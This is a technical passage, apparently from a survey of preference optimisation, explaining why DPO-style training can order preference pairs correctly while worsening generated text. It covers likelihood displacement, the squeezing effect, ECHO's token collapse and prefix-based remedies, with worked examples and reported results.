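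Chen and colleagues prove that even zero loss can leave a pair in the wrong order under identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The IPO loss is zero when training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to that of the rejected one, by $1/(2\tau)$ nats, where $\tau$ is a constant that the developer sets. If the reference model favored the rejected response by more than this, the trained model still ranks it higher.

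### What perfect training would achieve

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen answer, the two hidden scores differ by $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. A perfectly trained policy's implicit rewards differ by the same amount, so $\beta(m^*+c)=\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. Chen and colleagues write the result as a ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

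If 60% of raters agree and $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which is 4 nats, so perfect training can overcome a reference error of only about that size. With 75% agreement the limit is 11 nats, and with 90% it is 22. Correcting the 10-nat error in the pair from the background section would take just over 73% agreement. At 60%, the perfectly trained policy would still make the rejected answer 6 nats more likely than the chosen one, and this "wrong" ranking would be optimal under the objective. A smaller $\beta$ raises the limits but lets the policy move further from the reference model.

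Most datasets record a single verdict per pair, and training treats that verdict as if all raters agreed. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows, so a flexible enough model trained for long enough would rank every pair as labelled, including those on which raters are almost evenly split. In practice, developers stop training long before that.

Chen and colleagues call the accuracy of the perfectly trained policy the idealised ranking accuracy. They calculated it for Alpaca Farm, a dataset in which four people voted on each pair, using values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. They then compared the median with the likelihood accuracy of four open models. With summed log-probabilities, the models scored 40–42%, while the median idealised accuracies were 93–99%. With averaged log-probabilities, the models scored 53–54%, while the medians were 73–98%. The paper calls these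 differences the alignment gap, and they range from 19 to 59 percentage points.

Some of the ideal figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at $\beta=10$ shifts a pair by only 0.7 nats. With so small a shift, the ideal for Zephyr should be close to the 42% of pairs that its reference model gets right by summed likelihood, unless nearly half the pairs are almost tied. Yet the lowest ideal in the paper for Zephyr is 90%. At $\beta=0.1$, a more common setting, a unanimous vote shifts a pair by 69 nats, so a large gap is still plausible, but its exact size is uncertain. Four votes also can't establish odds of 1,000 to 1, because if 80% of people prefer an answer, four raters will all choose it 41% of the time.

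### Accuracy before and after training

The measured accuracies from 2024, mostly below 60%, don't depend on that calculation. Chen and colleagues' figures for Zephyr-7B show how little DPO changed them:

| Dataset | Summed, before DPO | Summed, after DPO | Per token, before DPO | Per token, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (test) | 46.2% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 23.5% | 23.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
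| Alpaca Farm | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9% | 79.6% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

Each figure comes from a sample of at most 1,000 examples, so changes of about a point may be noise. Preference training explains little of the high scores in the last row. Zephyr's base model, Mistral-7B, already scored 77% and 94% on that dataset, and even the much older GPT-2 scored 66% and 82%.

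Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, using HH-RLHF. They tracked whether the reference model and the current policy correctly ranked each pair in a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the held-out loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because the margins widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Accuracy rose substantially only long after the held-out loss had begun to climb, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Since these were training pairs, a failure to generalise can't explain the result. The experiments cover one dataset and models that are small by today's standards, but the threshold theorem holds for a model of any size.

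Other groups have found the same pattern. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ordered correctly by implicit reward, and found that almost half were in the wrong order by average log-likelihood per token. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, found that a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO had an accuracy of 55.9% by summed likelihood.

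### Why the push on a wrong pair fades

DPO's gradient explains much of this. It weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so $m=-c$ and every pair gets a weight of 0.5, whether the reference model ranks it correctly or is wrong by 50 nats. The weight then shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair that started 50 nats wrong has a weight of only 0.007 by the time the policy is about to rank it correctly, about a seventy-fifth of its initial weight. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

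A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues tried a Llama-3-8B model trained with SimPO, Meng and colleagues' method, whose loss uses the average log-likelihood per token and no reference model. This model still gave the rejected answer the higher summed log-probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

Their own remedy, HyPO, sets $c$ to zero in the loss whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer. The threshold for those pairs is then 0.693, however wrong the reference model was. With otherwise identical settings, likelihood accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, so about four pairs in ten were still ranked wrongly. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify errors in the data, because when the reference model disagrees with a label, the label is sometimes wrong.

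*FocalPO* (2025) does the opposite. It starts from Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects wrongly ordered pairs, and puts more weight on pairs that are already right. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 24.3% for DPO, 27.2% for FocalPO and 34.7% for HyPO, though that version of HyPO also used a stronger reference model and an added margin. FocalPO's gain suggests that a method can improve the generated text without concentrating on the pairs that the model gets wrong. More recently, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the reference model's temperature-zero answer. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected answer the higher likelihood.

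### When one model has to fit many pairs

The threshold theorem treats each pair separately, but all pairs share the same model parameters, so fitting some pairs can worsen the fit on others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three answers are equally likely.

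The data contain 50 comparisons of the first answer with the third, and five of each other pair. Raising $\theta$ fits the 50 comparisons, so DPO arrives at $\theta=0.40$, with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best answer is now the least likely. Setting $\beta=1$ reproduces these figures, and the average loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.669. But two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, and the average reward of the policy's answers has dropped from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO makes the best answer the most likely, and the average reward rises to 1.17. The reference model here gives the three answers equal probability, so implicit reward and likelihood rank them in the same order, and the errors lower both accuracies. A language model is far more flexible than this policy, though it also has far more answers to fit.

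### What the loss can guarantee for neural networks

The consistency theorems from search-engine research mostly assume that a model can learn any scoring function. In *Mind the Gap* (ICML 2026), Mohri and Zhong look for a guarantee that holds within a restricted class of functions, such as those a given neural network can represent. Their result concerns reward-model accuracy and implicit-reward accuracy, not likelihood accuracy.

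Leaving aside some correction terms, the guarantee would have the form

$$\text{excess ranking error}\;\le\;\Gamma(\text{excess loss})$$

Here "excess" means the amount above the lowest value any model in the class can achieve, and ranking error is the share of wrongly ordered pairs. The guarantee is useful if $\Gamma$ shrinks to zero along with the excess loss. Mohri and Zhong extend a result from *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) to prove that $\Gamma$ is always at least 1 for standard surrogate losses. Since ranking error can never exceed 1, the guarantee then rules nothing out.

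The proof needs three conditions. The class must contain a function that gives every answer a score of zero. For every pair, it must also contain a function that orders that pair correctly. Finally, for any positive number, however small, there must be a pair of different answers whose scores differ by less than that number under every function in the class. Mohri and Zhong call this last condition equicontinuity, though it is weaker than the textbook property of that name. They argue that language models meet it because these models process text as points in a continuous space, where near-synonymous answers lie close together and get almost the same score.

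Suppose a dataset has one such pair, on which all raters agree, and no function in the class can separate the two answers by more than 0.1 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the best achievable loss is about 0.688. The all-zero function has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 worse, but it doesn't rank the chosen answer higher, so its ranking error is 1 instead of 0. A function that ranks the rejected answer higher by 0.1 nats has a loss of 0.698, also close to the best. As the answers become more similar, the excess loss shrinks towards zero while the excess error stays at 1.

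The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is not true of DPO's loss, because an average loss near zero forces implicit-reward accuracy towards 100%, as shown at the start of this section. The theorem matters when even the best achievable loss is well above zero. Its third condition also excludes models that can scale up their scores without limit, since scaling turns any difference in scores into a large one. Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO's loss is consistent for such models if the dataset is finite and has no contradictory labels. But the proof relies on increasing the margins towards infinity, which developers avoid because it means overfitting.

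Their remedy is a margin $\gamma$. If every function in the class had to separate every two answers by at least $\gamma$ nats, a wrong ranking would cost at least $\beta\gamma$ more than a right one, and the excess error could be at most the excess loss divided by $\beta\gamma$. Continuous models can't satisfy this strictly. If a model prefers one answer for some prompts and the other for others, its score difference must pass through zero somewhere in between. So Mohri and Zhong shift the loss instead, to $\Phi(u-\gamma)$, where $u$ is the score difference in nats and $\Phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$ is the usual DPO loss. A wrongly ordered pair now costs at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$, and the guarantee becomes

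$$\text{excess ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{excess shifted loss}}{\Phi(-\gamma)}+A_\gamma$$

The extra term $A_\gamma$ depends on how well the class can meet the margin. Suppose all raters agree on each pair, $\beta=0.1$, and the model can separate answers by at most 50 nats. With $\gamma=10$, the bound multiplies the excess loss by 0.76 and $A_\gamma$ is at least 0.01. With $\gamma=50$, the multiplier falls to 0.20 but $A_\gamma$ is at least 0.14. For the near-synonyms that no function can separate by more than 0.1 nats, $A_\gamma$ is about 0.99 at $\gamma=10$, so the bound again guarantees almost nothing. The margin, which Mohri and Zhong call necessary for consistency, helps only with answers that the model can separate.

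They also propose a version called SA-DPO, in which the required margin grows with the difference in meaning between the two answers. On the most ambiguous fifth of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, it raised accuracy from 59% with DPO to 70%, and a small scoring model scored its answers higher than DPO's 58.5% of the time. However, score differences did not vanish in a separate test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, where DPO ended with an average margin of about 1.7 in the right direction.

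Larger margins don't always lead to better text. Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's target margin kept improving accuracy on held-out pairs, while the win rate first rose and then fell.

### Is low likelihood accuracy a fault?

Low likelihood accuracy is partly by design. Developers include the reference model in the objective so that its knowledge of fluent text counts alongside the raters' judgments. A policy that reversed all of the reference model's preferences would lose much of that knowledge.

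Length also affects the ranking. If every token has a log-probability of −1, an answer of 200 tokens is 100 nats less likely than one of 100 tokens, whatever their quality. If the longer answer is the preferred one, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would have to reduce the loss on that pair to about 0.00005 to reverse the order. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest reference errors were much longer than the easy ones.

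A good policy doesn't need to reverse such pairs. Suppose a policy writes one of 1,000 equally likely good long answers 90% of the time, and a single bad short answer the other 10%. Each good answer has a probability of 0.09%, so the bad one is more likely than any of them. If each good answer is paired with the bad one, likelihood accuracy is zero, although 90% of the policy's answers are good. Forcing long answers to be more likely can do harm. When Meng and colleagues removed the length correction from SimPO on Mistral-7B, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

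Neither point fully explains the low scores. Even with log-probabilities averaged per token, accuracy on several datasets was close to 50%. The idealised accuracy already allows for the reference model's influence, and at common values of $\beta$ it should still be well above what the models achieved. But Chen and colleagues do not recommend likelihood accuracy as a measure of quality, and they point out that a model could classify the pairs in a dataset very well and still write poor text.

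## What a pair comparison leaves unconstrained in the model's output

A policy can order every pair correctly and still write bad text, because pair losses and pair accuracies depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither the loss nor the accuracy. The same is true of listwise losses such as ListMLE, where the constant cancels in every fraction. Such a shift is harmless for a reward model, whose scores only serve to compare answers to the same prompt, but a policy's scores come from probabilities. If the log-probabilities of two answers both fall by 5 nats, each answer becomes about 150 times less likely. Since all the probabilities add up to one, other answers must gain what these two lost. The loss does not depend on which answers gain, so the probability can go to bad text.

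Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study implicit-reward accuracy, which they call "contextual preference accuracy", in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that for a model that can represent any function of a pair, this accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon}$ below the best possible value, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss. With an excess loss of 0.02, accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best. But they add that both answers may lose probability while their ratio improves, so high accuracy does not show that the generated text got better.

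### Four answers and one pair

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, each with a quality between 0 and 1. The training data contain one pair of these answers, so the other two are never compared. The table gives the policy's probabilities before training and two possible results of training.

| Answer | Quality | Before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
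| Rejected | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Unseen, good | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Unseen, bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.9497 | 0.047 |
| Average quality of generated answers | | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Before training, the policy gives the rejected answer a slightly higher probability than the chosen one. In both results, training makes the chosen answer 100 times more likely than the rejected one, so the policy now ranks the pair correctly. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.487 in both cases. Yet no measure computed on the pair can distinguish the two policies, even though the one in result A writes a worthless answer 95% of the time and the one in result B is better than the original.

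The KL penalty in RLHF would differ between the two results because it averages over answers that the policy itself writes. Result A diverges from the starting policy by 2.0 nats and result B by only 0.5. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but its loss evaluates the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only on answers in the dataset. In result A, the bad unseen answer has an implicit reward of +0.23 and the chosen answer −0.23, but training never evaluates the unseen answer's reward. If the policy trained on its own fresh samples, it would soon write the bad answer, and a judge could give it a low score.

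*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, two of which form the preference pair. The reference model gives those two a probability of 0.5 each and the unseen answer zero. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answer has zero probability, so a policy that writes the unseen answer 90% of the time can still minimize the loss. RLHF cannot produce that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a made-up task with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although the data did not cover that answer. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but the KL penalty helped PPO keep their probabilities low.

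The four-answer table shows only what the loss permits. Where the probability actually goes depends on how each update spreads through the network.

### Likelihood displacement

Both answers in a pair often become less likely during DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers and found that it fell steadily, so answers outside the data gained probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the training loss. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

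Earlier work attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability during training to limited model capacity or conflicts between training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with a single token for each answer. The prompts were statements with which the model had to agree or disagree. In every run, the preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case.

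The cause is how a model turns its internal state into probabilities. At each position, the network produces a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each token $v$ has a vector $w_v$, and the inner product $\langle w_v,h\rangle$ is the token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. The log-ratio of the probabilities of "No" and "Never" is therefore $\langle w_{\text{No}}-w_{\text{Never}},h\rangle$, and training moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{No}}-w_{\text{Never}}$. Subtracting the vectors removes what the two words have in common, mostly their negative meaning.

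A two-dimensional example reproduces the effect. Let the vectors be (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", so that the first number roughly measures agreement. The difference between the first two vectors is (1, 1). Starting from $h=(-1,2)$ and moving in that direction gives:

| Hidden state | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (unseen) | Log-ratio, chosen to rejected |
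|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1 nat |
| (−0.5, 2.5) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2 nats |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 4 nats |

The margin grows throughout. The chosen token's probability also rises at first, but "Yes" then becomes the most probable token because its vector has the largest inner product with (1, 1).

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a more general condition under the name "gradient entanglement". Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

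$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

The chosen answer's probability falls when the second term is larger than the first. This happens when the two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways and training against the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one's probability. Similarly, the rejected answer can gain probability if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$, as long as the chosen one gains more.

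Razin and colleagues derived a similar test that takes little compute. They sum the hidden states over all positions of the chosen answer to get $H_w$, do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$. They then sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Simpler measures of similarity, such as the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

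Their most worrying result is that DPO training meant to encourage refusals made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. They generated two answers to each unsafe prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO on the pairs. The model already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on held-out prompts. The models had learned to make one refusal less likely than another, but had moved probability to compliant answers, which most pairs didn't include.

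The drop disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented the drop, but improved refusal rates less than filtering did. They chose this setting because harm is easy to recognise there. Because DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, they infer that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following.

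### The squeezing effect

Pushing a token down can also concentrate probability on whatever the model already considers most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They analyse a simplified model with a softmax output and look only at the push against a rejected token $y$. If the tokens have probabilities $p_i$, a step of size $s$ changes the logits as follows:

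$$z_i\to z_i+s\,p_i\quad(i\neq y),\qquad z_y\to z_y-s\,(1-p_y)$$

Every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has. The most likely token gets the largest increase and always gains probability, while less likely tokens may lose probability.

For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and we push down the last one with $s=1$. The probabilities become 0.953, 0.042, 0.004 and 0.00002. The top token gains 0.053, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, because the rejected token's probability was only 0.0001 to begin with. If one of the middle tokens began a better answer, the policy will now write that answer less than half as often, even though no comparison rejected it.

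This lack of constraint matters most when the policy would hardly ever write the rejected answer, which is common in offline data from people or other models. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probabilities of many other answers, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. Under DPO, all of them eventually became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position of each chosen answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data, which means that probability had become more concentrated on the top tokens. A model with such a concentrated distribution is more likely to get stuck repeating phrases.

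As a remedy, they first trained the model to imitate the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would lower the probability of answers the model was already fairly likely to give. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, before DPO, this version won 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. These figures leave out degenerate answers, which both versions sometimes produced. The mathematical guarantee covers only the simplified model. When the chosen and rejected answers share the same preceding text, the upward push on the chosen answer can cancel much of the effect.

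Squeezing is one possible cause of likelihood displacement, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two as the same thing and addresses them by changing the optimiser. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that an answer the model already considered probable before DPO can become more probable even though nobody preferred it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and reduces it by tying the length-adjusted likelihoods to the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other penalties and proves a condition that any penalty must meet to mitigate displacement, though meeting it may not be enough.

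### ECHO: near-perfect ranking and one repeated token

The most extreme gap between ranking accuracy and output quality comes from *ECHO* (October 2026), in which Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. They used a listwise Plackett-Luce loss and scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model gave the best answer the highest score 99.5% of the time, and its accuracy on pairs, measured by average likelihood per token, was above 94%. But 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, most of them endless repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

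The original model had considered "textt" extremely unlikely, so squeezing towards an existing favourite cannot explain this. Li and colleagues compared the final hidden state at each position before and after training and split the change into two parts:

$$h_t=h_t^{\text{base}}+\bar b+r_t$$

Here $\bar b$, the common-mode offset, is the average change over all positions and many answers, and $r_t$ is what remains at position $t$. The offset was nearly the same for every prompt, with a median cosine similarity above 0.97 between single answers' offsets and the average. It was also similar for chosen and rejected answers (0.83 to 0.996). It raised the logit of "textt" everywhere, whatever the text was about.

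Such a shift barely changes the loss. If one token's logit rises far above the rest at every position, all the other tokens lose roughly the same number of nats, in both good and bad answers. Li and colleagues measured this by adding the trained offset to the original model's hidden states. On the driving lists, the chosen answers' scores fell by 65.1 nats per token and the rejected answers' scores by 65.2. Across four collapsing runs, the offset lowered scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list.

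They also prove that a small shift $\delta$ of all hidden states changes the loss only through its component along one direction, a weighted average of the differences between the score gradients of the chosen and rejected answers. Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves 4,095 directions perpendicular to that one where a small shift barely changes the loss. The offsets that collapsed the models lay mostly in these other directions, and their cosine with an equally weighted version of the loss's direction was at most 0.16.

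Four interventions test whether the offset causes the collapse:

- **Keeping one part.** When they added only $\bar b$ to the original hidden states, the repeated token came out on top at nearly every position of the rejected answers. Adding only $r_t$ rarely had this effect.
- **Hiding it from the loss.** They subtracted the offset before computing the rejected answers' scores, so that training could no longer lower those scores by growing it. The offset stayed long but turned away from the vocabulary vectors, and no token took over.
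- **Transplanting it.** Adding the trained offset to an untrained copy of the model made it repeat the token on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same length did not. When they removed the part of the offset that pointed at this token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
- **Removing it.** Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model cut degenerate texts from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The model then continued text normally, though it still did not answer in the required format.

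Together, these tests are strong evidence for a causal role, at least in the models on which Li and colleagues ran each one. The same training collapsed 14 of 17 base models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, within six times the standard training length. Twelve of them repeated a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, Llama-3.2-3B was trained for the full six times the standard length, while Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini only up to three times.

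### Why ordinary DPO did not collapse

The loss in these experiments keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart until the margin is unusually large. The gradient of a logistic loss falls to about 1% of its initial size once the margin, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches 5. With $\beta=0.12$ and scores averaged per token, this requires a margin of 42 nats per token. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ sums the scores over the whole answer, so for answers of 182 tokens it requires only about 0.3 nats per token. SimPO also averages but uses a larger $\beta$, so it requires about 2.4.

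Li and colleagues compared these losses on UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the base version of Llama-2-7B, before any instruction tuning. For each loss, the table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, measured by average likelihood per token, and the win rate over the starting model, as judged by Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model.

| Loss | Training length | Accuracy | Degenerate texts | Win rate |
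|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | standard | 68% | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | standard | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | threefold | 76% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | standard | 63% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | threefold | 64% | 1% | 66% |

Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 60% before DPO or SimPO training. DPO barely raised this but clearly improved the text, while SimPO raised it more and ruined the text. At the standard length, SimPO's texts were strings of unrelated words, which counting repetitions does not detect. The shared offset alone did not reproduce this kind of damage, so something else can also make accuracy and text quality diverge. The reference model does not explain why DPO avoided collapse, because adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent it.

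Across 17 such runs, accuracy and win rate had a rank correlation of −0.78, or −0.79 when a second reward model judged the outputs. This does not mean that higher accuracy generally makes text worse, because the runs mix different losses and nearly all of the correlation comes from the difference between two groups. The six runs that beat the base model, three of which used DPO, had accuracies of 63% to 66%, while the 11 that lost to it had accuracies of 67% to 76%. Among those 11, the correlation is only about −0.3. The accuracy measure also favours losses that train per-token likelihood directly, which DPO does not. The reward models used as judges also make errors.

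A smaller comparison avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues ran SimPO with its recommended settings on a Llama-3-8B model that had already learned to follow instructions. After three passes over the data, accuracy had risen from 62% to 67%, and the model beat its starting point on 63% of prompts. After nine passes, accuracy was 75%, but the win rate had fallen to 34%. The loss function and starting model were the same in both runs, and more training improved the ranking while making the text worse. No single token came to dominate the output in either run. This is only one pair of runs, but it is much closer to how developers train models than the collapses are.

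Li and colleagues also tried to control the offset directly by hiding it from the loss and penalising its length or its effect on the logits. This prevented collapse in four base models at up to three times the standard length. Three of those models had a matching run without offset control, and their accuracy stayed within two points of that run. This small difference is further evidence that accuracy had not been measuring the damage.

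### Early tokens and whole-answer scores

A pair comparison also doesn't determine how the margin is distributed across an answer's tokens. Suppose two 200-token answers differ from the first token on, and DPO with $\beta=0.1$ has shifted the log-ratio between them by 50 nats in favour of the chosen one. The loss is then below 0.01. If the shift is spread evenly, each position contributes only 0.25 nats. A policy that initially split its first token evenly between the two openings now picks the better one just 56% of the time. The other 44% of its answers begin like the rejected one, and all their later tokens are conditioned on that opening.

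When a model generates an answer, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which can accumulate. Scoring an existing answer hides this problem, because the model predicts each token from the answer's earlier text instead of its own. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that models are least certain about the first tokens, yet these make up a small part of a whole-answer score.

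One experiment tested how much the openings matter by cutting off the answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, having models complete the fragments, and scoring the results with a reward model. Completions of the chosen answers' openings scored higher than completions of the rejected ones, even when the fragments were short. The gap grew with longer fragments, but by less and less, so much of the difference in quality was determined early in the answer.

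Their remedy, prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. The gains in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 were largest for models with little previous preference training:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with POET | SimPO | SimPO with POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base setup | 12.9% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
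| Llama-3-8B, base setup | 16.9% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 33.8% |

In safety training, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses or complies, POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-7B. The benefit was less clear for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but its answers became shorter and its unadjusted win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%.

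It is uncertain how much of this comes from better openings, because equal lengths also remove DPO's tendency to reward length. Several of Xiao and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that removing this tendency matters a great deal. Cutting both answers to half their original lengths gave Mistral-7B with DPO a win rate of 17.2%, but making the lengths equal first and then halving them gave 24.9%. SamPO, which equalises length by counting a random subset of tokens and does not favour early ones, reached 22.4%. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight, reached 15.1%.

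The SimPO results are better evidence for the role of openings, because SimPO already averages over length. With SimPO, SamPO brought no gain, while POET added about four points. Using only the first half of the equalised answers worked even better, at 26.1%, so the later tokens contributed little that was useful.

Cutting an answer can also remove the reason people preferred it. In three tests, a reward model ranked between 91.4% and 98.5% of pairs in the same order after the cut. POET lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points on a dataset where the two answers in each pair were close in quality and 93.8% of pairs kept their order. Xiao and colleagues warn that POET may also fail on tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive token can be the last one.

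## Experiments comparing a model's pair accuracy with the text it writes

The examples and collapses described so far prove that a policy can order pairs well and still write badly, but they do not show how pair accuracy and text quality are related in ordinary preference training. Several groups have tested this by training policies, measuring how many pairs each one orders correctly, and having a judge rate the text it generates.

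### One loss on old and fresh answers

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know why policies that train on their own samples tend to produce better text than policies trained offline. So that both kinds of training used the same labels, they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on existing comparisons and treated its preferences as the truth. They then used this "golden" model to relabel the training pairs in four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots.

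Tang and colleagues trained the offline policies, which had 770 million parameters, directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. For the online policies, they trained a second, smaller preference model on the same relabelled pairs. The policy wrote two answers to a prompt, the smaller preference model picked the better one, and the policy trained on that pair, again with the IPO loss. The online policies therefore had no more access to the golden judge than the offline ones.

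The golden judge measured win rates by comparing each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong baseline policy. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting model. At the same KL divergence from that model, online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Better tuning of the online runs cannot explain their advantage, because they used only one setting while the offline runs covered many.

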